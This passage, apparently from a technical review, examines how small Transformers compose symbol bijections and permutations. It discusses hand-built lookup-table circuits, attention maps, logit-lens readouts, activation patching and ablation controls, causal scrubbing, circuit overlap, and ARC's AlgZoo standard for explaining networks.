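ReLU(sₓ + o_F − 1),

where sₓ is the entry for the symbol, o_F is the entry for the operator, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both entries are 1, the result is 1. If only one of them is 1, the sum is 0, and if neither is, ReLU turns −1 into 0. Each unit is a logical AND, so exactly one of the 12 fires. This supplies the nonlinear step without which no network could get both A and B right.

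When the unit for (F, x) fires, the second weight matrix adds 1 to the entry for F(x) and subtracts 1 from the entries for x and F. Only the result F(x) remains in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix reads the entries as scores. On the prompt "B A 0", the circuit runs twice:

| Pass | Current symbol | Operator with the same code | Vector before the MLP | Unit that fires | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
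| 1 | 0 | B | (1, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (B, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | (0, 1, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0) | (A, 1) | 2 |

On the prompt "A B 0", the first pass also gives 1, so the current symbol in the second pass is the same as before. But the matching code now belongs to B, so the unit (B, 1) fires and the output is 0. The circuit applies the operators in the right order only because of the position codes.

### Differences from the published matrices and from real networks

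Ramesh and colleagues use chains of three operators in their construction, so the codes repeat every three positions. (One line of the proof implies a distance of four, but the matrices work only with three.) Their hidden units also have no constant term. Each has weight 1 for its symbol, 0 for its own operator and −1 for every other operator. Exactly one operator is present at a data token, so the weighted sum is sₓ − (1 − o_F), the same as the formula above.

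The two versions differ at the operator tokens. Each operator token attends to itself, which doubles its vector, so the simplified formula gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for all four units of that operator. In the published version, these units stay at zero. The difference is harmless in a one-layer network because attention reads the token vectors before the MLP changes them, and nobody uses the predictions at those positions.

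Both versions leave out the attention softmax and the normalization steps. They also keep position codes in separate entries, while the trained networks add them to the token vectors. Their final scores are too close together to give a confident prediction. With 10 symbols and 21 operators, the correct token has a score of 1 and the other 30 have 0, so its probability is e/(e + 30), or about 8%. It is still the most likely token, and multiplying the unembedding matrix by 10 raises its probability to 99.9%.

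A more important simplification is that the construction handles only one symbol, at the current position, while the real task uses strings of six symbols. When the network writes the first symbol of a new string, its current token is the last symbol of the old string, and the symbol it needs is five positions back. This distance stays the same for the rest of the string. Attention therefore has to fetch a symbol as well as an operator, and the MLP must distinguish the fetched symbol from the one at the current position. Ramesh and colleagues say their construction extends to several data tokens but do not give the matrices.

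The proof shows that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate matter.

### The operator as an address in a table

In the hand-built circuit, B's vector contains no information about swapping 0 and 1. It is a label that, together with the symbol, picks out one hidden unit. The output weights of B's four units contain everything the circuit has about what B does. The MLP is thus a lookup table, with the operator as the row and the symbol as the column:

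| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| I | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Changing one entry does not affect the others. The circuit does not rely on operators being invertible. It would work just as well if the row for B were 0, 0, 0, 0, although B would no longer be one-to-one. The row for A contains enough information to reverse A, since each output occurs once, but the circuit cannot look up an input from its output. An operator that subtracts 1 would therefore need its own token and its own four units. The circuit also does not use the fact that A is an addition, although networks trained on operators with such structure can find solutions other than a table.

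The MLP has the same weights at every position, so the network can reuse one table at every step. With 21 operators and ten symbols, that table needs 210 entries to cover all chains, whereas separate tables for the 3,125 in-order chains would need 31,250.

One unit per entry is a convenient design but not the smallest. If the unembedding matrix reads only the symbol entries, a symbol stays the same whenever no unit fires. The identity then needs no units, and B needs them only for 0 and 1. Six units would be enough for the example instead of 12.

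### Attention in a trained one-layer network

To look for this circuit, Ramesh and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 50 random in-order chains of five symbol bijections. They kept the operators in the prompt fixed, ran 1,000 different inputs through the network and averaged the attention weights. At each step, the network attended to two tokens: the operator for that step and the symbol it acts on. The pattern was the same for other choices of operators.

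This fits the proposal well, including the need to fetch two tokens. Averaging could not have produced the pattern. Attention weights are never negative, so if the average is concentrated on two tokens, nearly all the individual maps must be too, although the split may vary from input to input.

But an attention map shows only where attention goes, not what it copies or whether the copy matters. In the hand-built circuit, for example, each data token attends to itself with full weight but receives nothing. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), which studies chains of two operators, treats its attention maps as descriptive and relies on corruption tests for causal evidence. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) also goes beyond maps, using activation edits based on its circuit to steer a small Transformer's behaviour.

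Two behavioural results make it more plausible that attention mainly serves to select the operator. In a one-layer Transformer, accuracy did not depend on the number of attention heads, as one would expect if a single head can select the operator. LSTMs, which have no attention, did much better when Ramesh and colleagues placed each operator token directly before the string it produces, which left the model less to select. The best LSTM reached 88.5% on in-order chains in this format, compared with at most 28.8% on unseen chains in the usual format. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the LSTMs in the new format trained on 100 chains instead of 50, and their score includes the trained chains. These LSTMs still did worse than the Transformer, so finding the operator was not their only difficulty.

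### Where the answer first appears

Ramesh and colleagues tested the MLP's role by passing the residual stream after each attention block and each MLP through the model's own output layer and checking how often the top-scoring token was correct. Interpretability researchers often call this method a logit lens. In a 12-layer network trained on 100 in-order chains, accuracy rose sharply after the MLPs of the last few layers and rarely after attention. In a one-layer network, the whole increase came after the MLP. They conclude that the MLP computes the function entirely.

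The paper calls this a linear probe, but it has no trained parameters of its own. It can detect an answer only if the answer is already in the format that the output layer reads. The curve would look the same if attention had computed the result in another format and the MLP had only translated it. In the worked example, applying the output layer after attention in the first pass gives both 0 and B a score of 1 and the correct answer a score of 0, even though the vector contains everything needed to find the answer.

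For the one-layer network, the attention map helps close this gap. If the attention weights are the same for every input, the vector that reaches the MLP is a sum of terms that each depend on a single token. If the answer were read directly from that sum, the score of each output would be a contribution from the operator plus a contribution from everything else, which is the additive scheme that fails on A and B in the four-symbol example.

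It fails for any two different bijections. Let d(y) again be the amount by which A favours output y more than B does. Whenever A and B disagree on an input x, getting both right requires d(A(x)) > d(B(x)), so d increases when we move from B(x) to A(x). We can start at any such output y = B(x), move to A(x), then find the input that B maps to this new output and repeat the step. Both maps are one-to-one and there are finitely many symbols, so the path must eventually return to y, which would require d(y) to be greater than itself.

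A one-layer network with fixed attention weights therefore needs its MLP to apply two different bijections, whatever format it uses internally. With many-to-one operators, it may not need it. For example, if one operator always gives 0 and another always gives 1, the additive scheme is enough. The one-to-one property thus lets a researcher conclude that the MLP is necessary, although the circuit itself doesn't use the property.

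The argument requires attention weights to be constant for individual inputs, which an average does not quite establish. It also does not extend to the 12-layer network, where attention in later layers operates on vectors that earlier MLPs have changed.

### Embeddings and the number of hidden units

The hand-built circuit keeps operators and symbols in separate entries, so their vectors are orthogonal. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar separation in the trained networks. The inner products between operator tokens and data tokens were close to zero, except for five tokens that all stand for the identity.

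This is weak support because random vectors in 120 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of 1/√120, or about 0.09. Embeddings also describe tokens before attention, which may transform an operator's vector in any linear way before adding it to the residual stream, so the MLP's input could look quite different.

When training included only in-order chains, operators in the same slot had correlated embeddings rather than orthogonal ones. The hand-built circuit has no such correlation. It may be a by-product of the training objective. The network learns to predict every next token, including the operators in the prompt, where any operator from the slot is plausible. Because the network uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, giving these operators a common direction is an easy way to raise all their scores at once. The network could also be using the correlation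 to find the right operator.

The size of the MLP is another point of comparison. The construction needs 210 hidden units for 21 operators and ten symbols, and Ramesh and colleagues report that trained one-layer networks need at least 500. They consider the figures fairly close and conjecture that the extra units make training easier. (If the identity really had five tokens, there were 25 operator tokens and a unit for each pair would take 250.)

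However, they varied the embedding dimension and always gave the MLP four times as many hidden units, so 500 units correspond to an embedding dimension of 125. The smaller networks may have failed because their residual stream was too narrow. In any case, counting units would not identify a table, as the six-unit version of the example shows. Identifying one would require checking whether individual units respond to single pairs.

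### How quickly the table fills up

If the network uses a shared table, then once an operator has appeared in some training chains, the network should be able to apply it in other chains, whatever other operators they contain. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of random in-order chains, and their figures allow a rough check of this.

The chance that n random chains all miss a particular one of a slot's five options is 0.8ⁿ. A test chain is solvable only if training included all five of its options, which has probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)⁵, and guessing gets 10% of the symbols right in the remaining chains. This gives the average score of a learner that masters every operator it has seen:

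| Chains in training | Ideal learner, average | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 61% | 43.7% |
| 15 | 85% | 68.2% |
| 20 | 95% | 86.0% |
| 25 | 98% | 92.8% |
| 30 | 99% | 96.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The networks come close to the ideal with about 20 or more chains. With only five, the result depends heavily on which chains are drawn, which probably explains why the measured figure is higher than the average. A network with a separate table for each chain would have stayed near 10% throughout. The results are therefore good evidence that the network reuses what it learns about an operator, though we can infer little from them about how it stores this knowledge.

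The exception is the training set of 21 prompts with at most one operator besides the identity. It covers every operator, but the average accuracy was 14%. Attention may be fetching symbols from the wrong place. The operator in such a prompt always acts on a copy of the original input, so a network could learn to fetch symbols from the original input, which would fail when one operator follows another. The hand-built circuit cannot fail this way, because its only symbol is already at the current position.

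### Position or slot

The hand-built circuit finds operators by position, copies whatever operator is there and uses the same table at every step, so, unlike the trained networks, it would handle out-of-order chains perfectly. A 12-layer network trained on 100 in-order chains had 100% accuracy on in-order chains, but only 11% to 13%, close to guessing, when a single operator was in the wrong slot. One failed step is enough to cause this, because later bijections can't turn a wrong value back into the right one.

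So these networks learned something narrower than the construction. Attention may select a token from the third slot's group of operators instead of the token in third place. The correlated embeddings would make selecting by group easy, and in-order prompts, including attention maps made from them, cannot distinguish the two. Alternatively, attention may fetch the right operator and the MLP may fail to apply it. In the construction the MLP ignores the position codes, but if B appeared only at the first step in training, nothing would have required the trained MLP to ignore them. Replacing activations inside the network could show which part fails.

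A circuit that relies on absolute positions would break if the prompt were shifted by one place. Exoo and colleagues added random padding to their sequences to prevent such solutions.

### Deeper networks

The attention map described above comes from a one-layer network, but the main experiments used 12 layers. Ramesh and colleagues say patterns are hard to see in the attention maps of a 12-layer network, and they do not show any of those maps. Their evidence for deeper networks comes from the output-layer probe, which they applied to networks with up to 60 layers. The probe's accuracy rose mostly in the later layers, and more gradually in deeper networks.

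The published ICML paper is inconsistent about where accuracy increases sharply in this experiment. The caption of the appendix figure says the increase comes after an attention layer in all architectures, but the text next to it, the main text and the caption of the main figure all say it comes after the MLPs. The appendix caption is probably a mistake, and it was already in the February 2024 preprint. The abstract on the proceedings website says that attention layers "seem to select" the operator, while the abstract in the paper itself states this as a fact.

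For deeper networks, Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the MLP in each layer implements some of the operators, and that attention in that layer checks whether the prompt contains one of them and, if so, passes the data through the MLP. In the one-layer circuit, attention brings every operator to the same lookup table, whereas in a deep network the operator token would also determine which layer applies the operator. The probe results are consistent with this, but they don't show which operators any particular layer applies.

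## Testing the circuit by intervention

Ramesh and colleagues used attention maps and readouts to support the select-then-apply circuit, in which attention selects the operator and the MLP applies it. Both methods observe the network as it runs normally. A stronger test is to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected if the network uses this circuit.

### Ablating a component

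Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, often zero. In the hand-built circuit for the four-symbol example, zeroing attention's output on the prompt "B 0" leaves the vector (1, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0), which contains a symbol but no operator. No hidden unit fires, so the circuit outputs the input symbol unchanged.

Setting a component's output to zero may give the later parts of a network a value they never receive in normal operation, so many researchers replace the output with its average over a set of prompts. If A, B and the identity I are equally common, this average is an equal mix of the three operators. Each of the three hidden units for the current symbol then fires at a third of its usual strength, and the circuit in effect favors the result that the most operators give for that symbol.

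| Input | Correct answer for B | After zero ablation | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | tie between 0, 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit cannot work without attention, yet it still gets two of the four inputs right after zero ablation of attention and three after mean ablation. The result depends on the replacement value and the operator tested. Even a large drop in accuracy would show only that the network needs the component, not what the component contributes.

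### Patching A in place of B

Activation patching gives a more specific prediction. The researcher saves an activation from one prompt, the source, and inserts it at the same place while the network processes another prompt, the base. If the base is "B 2" and the source is "A 0", patching in attention's output from the source gives the MLP the symbol 2 together with operator A. The unit (A, 2) fires, and the output should be A(2) = 3.

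| What the patch transfers | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | B(2) = 2 |
| The operator alone | A(2) = 3 |
| The source's symbol, with or without its operator | A(0) = B(0) = 1 |

Neither prompt asks for A(2), so the network cannot have copied the answer 3 from either run.

The source must contain a different symbol from the base. If the source were "A 2", the two prompts would have the same token at the answering position, so after the patch the MLP would receive exactly the vector it received in the source run. A one-layer network would then have to output A(2), whatever the mechanism. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* contains a similarly uninformative result from a different task. Changes to the input cut accuracy to about 6%, and restoring the original activations gave a recovery of at least 98.6% at all three points tested. One of these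 points was the embedding layer, where the patch undoes the change to the input, so the figures do not locate the computation.

In a trained one-layer network, attention also has to fetch the symbol from a string, so patching its whole output would transfer the wrong symbol. A researcher can instead run both operators on a third string w and add the difference, Attn(A, w) − Attn(B, w), to attention's output on the base prompt. The contribution of w cancels out if the attention weights do not depend on the string. If the researcher adds the difference only at the position where the network writes the third symbol of the new string, that symbol should follow A and the other five should follow B. No prompt has such a mixed string as its correct output, so producing one would be strong evidence for the circuit.

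### Choosing inputs and controls

A patch is informative only if A and B give different results. On input 0 in the example, both give 1, so a successful patch would look the same as one that did nothing. Two random bijections on ten symbols agree on any given symbol with probability 1/10, so they agree on one symbol on average. About a tenth of randomly chosen patches are therefore uninformative, and patching would score 10% even if it had no effect. Excluding inputs on which the operators agree lowers this baseline to zero.

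The source's symbol z also matters, because A(z) or B(z) may equal one of the other results. If x and z are two different random symbols, A(x), B(x), A(z) and B(z) are all different in 8/10 × 7/9 ≈ 62% of cases. For position permutations, a patch with no effect would get 25% of the symbols right on random strings, the same as the guessing baseline, and 17% on strings of six different symbols.

Some interventions should change nothing. Inserting attention's output from "B 0" into "B 2" replaces B with B, so the answer should stay 2. In a chain of two operators, a source that differs only in its second operator should leave the first step unaffected. As another control, a random vector of the same length as the real patch may well disrupt the answer, but it should not produce A(x) more often than chance.

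The same procedure could show why networks trained only on in-order chains fail when an operator is in an unfamiliar slot. The researcher would take B's contribution from a prompt where B is in its usual slot and insert it at the step where the network fails. If the answer becomes correct, the MLP can apply B at that step and attention caused the failure. If the answer stays wrong, the MLP is probably the cause, although the inserted vector might also contain information about the old slot.

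### The 48-of-49 experiment

The operator experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* altered the prompt instead of the activations. It used seven operators on six-bit integers: XOR, OR, AND, NOR, NAND and shifts by one place to the left or right. The prompt does not name the operators. It gives five numbers a, b, c, d and u that satisfy

(a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c = d,

and the model has to infer the operators ∘₁ and ∘₂. It then writes out e = a ∘₁ b and f = e ∘₂ u, along with the names of both operators. The model is an encoder-decoder Transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the prompt and another writes the answer. Each stack has two layers, and the whole model has about 180,000 parameters.

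Each run trained on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operators, with about 3,000 examples of each. The experiment withheld each pair in turn, using three random seeds per pair. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on the pair, compared with 88% to 94% on trained pairs. The best similarity-based baseline never exceeded 18.2%. Another baseline estimated each operator's truth table from the training data and tried every pair. It scored at least 99.2% on the seven withheld pairs listed, so the training data contained far more usable information than the Transformer exploited.

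Accuracy on "XOR then OR" fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when the model output only the operator names, without the intermediate values. "Right shift then XOR" reached only 28.2% even with the intermediate values. The paper's explanation is that right shift is many-to-one, so the training data rule out fewer wrong solutions.

The main intervention started from 200 examples of "XOR then OR" whose numbers fit only that pair. Replacing c and d with values that fit a different second operator led the model to name that operator in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the operator. Changing a and b to fit a different first operator left the model's answer for the second operator unchanged in 94% to 100% of cases.

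A cruder test replaced one number at a time with a random value. Replacing a or b changed the first inferred operator in 62% to 74% of cases, and replacing c or d changed the second in 69% to 79%. The number u is a control because it is needed only to compute f, after the operators are known. Replacing u changed either operator in at most 3% of cases.

These tests show which numbers the model uses to infer each operator, but little about how it infers them. Nearly every altered prompt describes one of the 48 trained pairs, on which the model was already accurate. Any model with that accuracy, including one that had stored the pairs separately, would respond in much the same way. Patching activations could show whether this model stored the pairs separately.

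One ablation removed a single attention head that links the decoder to the encoder. Accuracy fell from 69% to 47% on the withheld pair "XOR then OR", but by only 1.7 percentage points on trained pairs. The head may be particularly important for new combinations. Alternatively, the model's predictions may have been less certain on the withheld pair, so the same disturbance changed more of them.

### A circuit that climbs a tree

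*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested a circuit that repeats one operation several times. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal and the root. The model has to write the path from root to goal. At a fork, it must work out which branch contains the goal before writing the next node. The Transformer has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

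The proposed circuit works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, attention copies each parent node to the position of its child, and the goal to the final position. Each later layer can then look up the parent of the current node, which moves the search one level up the tree. With six layers, the search can move up at most five levels this way. In operator terms, "parent of" is a many-to-one function that the prompt defines by listing its values.

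Brinkmann and colleagues first used probes to look for complete edges. At the child's position, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score reached only 0.19. The parent comes first in the prompt, so attention at its position has no access to the child. These results fit the proposed circuit but do not show that later layers use the copied edges.

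For causal evidence they used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is correct. If the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 levels above the goal, its output from one tree should work equally well in any other tree with the same node at that level. The score is

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L_model is the normal test loss, L_scrubbed the loss after the swap, and L_random the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A value of 1 means that the swap did no harm.

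For paths of up to five steps, the score was close to 1. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but it failed for the last two layers, where swapping outputs made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

A high score does not by itself show that a head contributes, because a head that contributes nothing would also pass. Replacing B with B in the operator circuit has the same weakness, so a test that predicts no change should be paired with one that predicts a particular change.

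Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model handles longer paths partly by climbing the tree from several nodes at once. It stores the partial paths at positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas. To test this, they replaced the activations at these positions after the fourth layer with activations from another tree. The replacement had no effect up to a path depth of four and very little at five, but a significant effect beyond that, as the account predicts. They measured the effect using the difference in score between the correct next node and the one suggested by the other tree. This measure can detect a partial effect, but it can also rise while some third answer has the highest score. To support a claim like "the output will be A(x)", one should also report how often A(x) has the highest score.

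The partial paths did not fully explain the model's behavior either. The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, a useful heuristic when the goal is far away. The model therefore uses at least three methods for one task, and a study of only short paths would have found just one of them. The analysis is also limited, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but examined only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

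### Do different operations share components?

If a network has reusable parts, the circuits for related operators should overlap. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) tested this with ten string operations. Copy, reverse, swap (exchanges the first and last symbols) and shift (moves the first symbol to the end) permute the positions in a string. Echo repeats the last symbol, and repeat writes the whole string twice. The other four operations act on two strings, for example by joining them or deleting one. A single encoder-decoder Transformer with about 58 million parameters learned all ten, with accuracies of 83% to 100%.

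For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues then searched for a small set of neurons that reproduces the model's outputs. They trained a mask that keeps some neurons and fixes the rest at their average values. The training objective rewards agreement with the full model and penalizes the number of neurons kept. They checked the method on four Transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from known programs, and it recovered every neuron in the true circuits.

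In the trained model, the circuits contained between 13% of the neurons (copy) and 39% (prepend, which joins two strings in reverse order). Mondorf and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of neurons they share by the number in at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while reverse, swap and shift scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another. These three circuits each contain about 16% of the neurons, and two random sets of that size would score only about 0.09 on average, so the sharing is substantial. Some of it may arise only because certain layers are important for every operation.

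The repeat and swap circuits could copy strings better than the copy circuit could repeat or swap them. The repeat circuit copied 90% of strings correctly and the swap circuit 65%, but the copy circuit swapped only 16% correctly and repeated none. The inputs and outputs used in such tests must be chosen with care. On swap, the copy circuit's agreement with the full model was 0.64 (on a scale from 0 to 1) over all output positions, but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

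Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every neuron that belongs to either one.

| Operation tested | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, with repeat and reverse | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Shift, with swap and reverse | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Reverse, with swap and reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

They take the gains as a sign of some modularity. However, repeating and then reversing a string does not produce an echo, so the combined circuit is not composing the two operations. The full model can already echo, and the combined circuit contains roughly 28% of its neurons, nearly twice as many as the echo circuit. Restoring that many neurons might recover some of this ability, whatever they normally do. Adding an equal number of random neurons to the repeat circuit would be a good control. The decline on reverse is also hard to reconcile with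 cleanly separate modules, because the combined circuit still contains all the neurons of the reverse circuit.

Mondorf and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee completeness. They also found notably different circuits when they fixed the excluded neurons at zero instead of at their averages. The hand-built circuit also gave different answers on input 0 under zero and mean ablation.

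### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions and searched exhaustively for arrangements of logic gates that could explain the networks' behaviour. Several incompatible explanations met the usual criteria. Different parts of the same network could account for its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and one algorithm could match the activations in more than one place.

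*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* cites this result and claims only that its networks compute XOR, not that it has found the one circuit responsible. That limit is sensible, but it leaves open how the networks compute XOR.

A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), examined when the problem arises, again in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that make a network sparser were only weakly associated with a unique circuit. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. If these results carry over to Transformers, operator networks probably have redundant circuits too, because their MLPs have more hidden units than the hand-built lookup table needs.

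How much this matters depends on how the competing explanations differ. If they differ only in which of two interchangeable heads they include, the completeness test resolves the difference, because it requires the circuit to include both.

Other disagreements concern the order of the computation. A deep network might apply every operator to the symbol first and then select the right result. Patching in operator A would still give A(x), so the test described above cannot rule this out, but a double intervention can. On the prompt "B x", the researcher overwrites the place where the network would have stored A(x) with some other symbol y, then patches in operator A. The output should be y if the network selects among finished results, and A(x) if it selects the operator first.

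Some alternatives differ only in description. For example, the hidden unit for (B, 0) can be described as operator B's entry for the symbol 0 or as the symbol 0's entry for operator B. Both descriptions refer to the same weights and predict the same result for every intervention.

### A stricter standard: AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a definition of explanation that does not require choosing between such descriptions. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) defines an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, or in practice its accuracy. The estimate must follow deductively from the model's structure, without running the model on examples and counting its mistakes. To be accurate, the estimate must account for the model's errors as well as its successes.

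ARC's practical criterion for such an estimate is its mean squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with the error from testing the model on random inputs. ARC also uses a stricter criterion, surprise accounting, which is the number of unexpected facts that must be checked for the explanation, counted in bits, plus how surprising the true accuracy remains afterwards. Hilton considers a model fully understood if this total does not exceed the bits of optimization used to select it.

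The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied family consists of recurrent networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | incomplete |

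In the smallest network, the difference between the two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, it matters only which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they match to about one part in 2¹¹. This leaves an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters takes 14 bits, the comparisons in the four regions 4 bits, and the two close matches about 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly the amount of information needed to find the network in training.

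Checking every region becomes impractical in larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, the ARC researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling, but they are less certain that they fully understand this network.

ARC's researchers identified what some of the neurons in the 432-parameter network compute. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others each compute the maximum with a different number left out. Comparing these maxima reveals which number is the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. They could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their version. They had explained only five of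 the 16, most of the others had dense connections, and the approximation errors were growing. ARC therefore had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy and published the problem as a challenge. Martin Keane took it up and divided the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", but said he did not understand the whole picture.

ARC's standard is much more demanding than the one behind most circuit studies. Intervention can show that attention supplies the operator even if no one can derive the network's accuracy from its weights. That causal claim may be enough for some purposes, such as predicting the effect of a particular edit. Hilton argues that networks with a few hundred parameters should become easy to understand before anyone can expect to fully understand language models.

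A one-layer Transformer with the 120-dimensional residual stream of Ramesh and colleagues' main model and an MLP of the usual width has about 173,000 attention and MLP weights, 400 times as many weights as the network that ARC could not fully explain. The tables for twenty random bijections on ten symbols contain 20 × log₂(10!) ≈ 436 bits of information, and training had to supply at least that much for the network to learn them, so an explanation could check every entry and still meet ARC's standard. It would also have to account for attention weights that are not exactly 0 or 1, the normalization steps, and any hidden units that respond to several pairs. If a patch gives A(x) on 97 of 100 inputs, it supports the select-then-apply circuit, but a full explanation would also have to predict the three failures.

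## Composing several operators in a single pass

In the direct format, the network writes only the final string. Given the prompt "B A 0", it has to answer 2 without first writing 1, so if it composes the two operators, it must do so inside its layers.

### Results in the direct format

Ramesh and colleagues trained their Transformers on three kinds of chain in this format. Each slot had its own set of operators.

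| Operators in the chain | Possible chains | Chains in training | Unseen chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five symbol bijections | 3,125 | up to 2,000 | failure |
| Two symbol bijections | 625 | up to 500 | failure |
| One symbol bijection, one position permutation | 625 | 250 | success |

In the step-by-step format, 100 chains of five bijections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the whole set. The averages for the direct format can be misleading because the curve for two bijections covers all 625 pairs. A network that memorized 500 of them and guessed on the rest would score about 82%.

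Ramesh and colleagues explain the success in the last row by noting that symbol bijections change a token's value, while position permutations change its place. They speculate that this separation is important for generalization in the direct format. It could help because the network doesn't have to build an intermediate string or perform the same kind of operation twice. If f is the symbol bijection and the permutation moves the symbol at position p(j) to position j, the new symbol at position j is f(x_p(j)), so attention can fetch the symbol from position p(j) and an MLP can apply f to it. LSTMs trained on the same 250 pairs did worse on these chains, with accuracies between 22.5% and 69.1% depending on their size.

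### Does every layer need its own copy of an operator?

Ramesh and colleagues trace the failure on bijections to the fixed order of the layers. A network that applies B in an early layer and A in a later one can compute "B then A" but not "A then B", because the data have already passed B's layer by the time A is applied. A network that handles both orders may therefore have to learn both operators in both layers.

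They prove that such a network exists. For a chain of three operators, it has three layers, each containing the complete lookup table from the one-layer circuit. The position codes have three parts, one for each layer. The first layer uses only the first part, which directs the data token to the first operator. The second and third layers use the other two parts to direct it to the second and third operators. On "B A 0", a two-layer version would look up (B, 0) in its first layer, which replaces 0 with 1, and (A, 1) in its second, which gives 2. With 21 operators, ten symbols and five steps, the five tables have 5 × 210 = 1,050 entries, compared with 210 in the step-by-step circuit.

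The proof shows only that these weights can exist. The claim that trained networks need copies is a conjecture. The paper's layer-by-layer readouts don't help in looking for copies because they come from step-by-step networks.

The conjecture also does not fit the experiments it was meant to explain, in which every operator except the identity belonged to one slot in both training and testing. A network could store the first slot's operators in an early layer, the second slot's in the next, and so on. This would need 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 table entries, including the identity's, and only the identity would be stored more than once. Repeated storage is a good reason to expect trouble with out-of-order chains, but the direct-format networks already failed on in-order ones.

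### How many training chains the argument predicts

Ramesh and colleagues also tried to estimate how much more training data the direct format needs. They assume that attention always finds the right operator, that each chain's operators are drawn at random from all F operators, and that a network learns an operator as soon as it has appeared in the training data. In the step-by-step format, an appearance in any slot is enough, but in the direct format the operator has to appear in every slot, once for each layer that needs a copy of it.

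This is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every member of a set. The expected number for F members is F × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/F), or about 77 draws for F = 21. A step-by-step chain of five operators supplies five draws, so about 15 chains should be enough. In the direct format, each slot needs its own full collection and receives one draw per chain, so a single slot takes about 77 chains. All five collections must be complete, which raises the figure to roughly 110. This does not change Ramesh and colleagues' comparison, in which the two formats differ by a factor of about the chain length.

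None of these figures comes close to 2,000. The predicted gap between the formats also disappears for the chains used. Each slot had only five options, so in either format it takes about 18 random chains on average for every option to appear in its slot. In a sample of 2,000 chains, each option appears about 400 times, and each pair of options in two neighbouring slots appears about 80 times.

The answers can also be worked out from the training data by substitution, as in the coverage analysis of Chang and colleagues. Because C is one-to-one, the trained pairs "A then C", "D then C" and "D then B" determine the answer for a withheld pair "A then B". With 500 of 625 pairs in training, a withheld pair has nearly 300 such triples on average.

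Ramesh and colleagues are aware that their count falls short. They suggest that gradient descent finds weights that memorize the training chains instead of weights that generalize. They add that recovering the separate operators from their compositions is computationally hard, since it resembles finding a smallest set of elements that generates a group. The second point is doubtful for these data, because the substitution just described is a short calculation.

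### Why training might end in memorization

Memorization is feasible here. The tables for 500 pairs have 5,000 entries and those for 2,000 five-step chains have 20,000, while the 12-layer model has about two million weights in its attention and MLP parts. The training set of 100,000 sequences contains 600,000 symbols of final output, so each entry for the 2,000 chains appears about 30 times.

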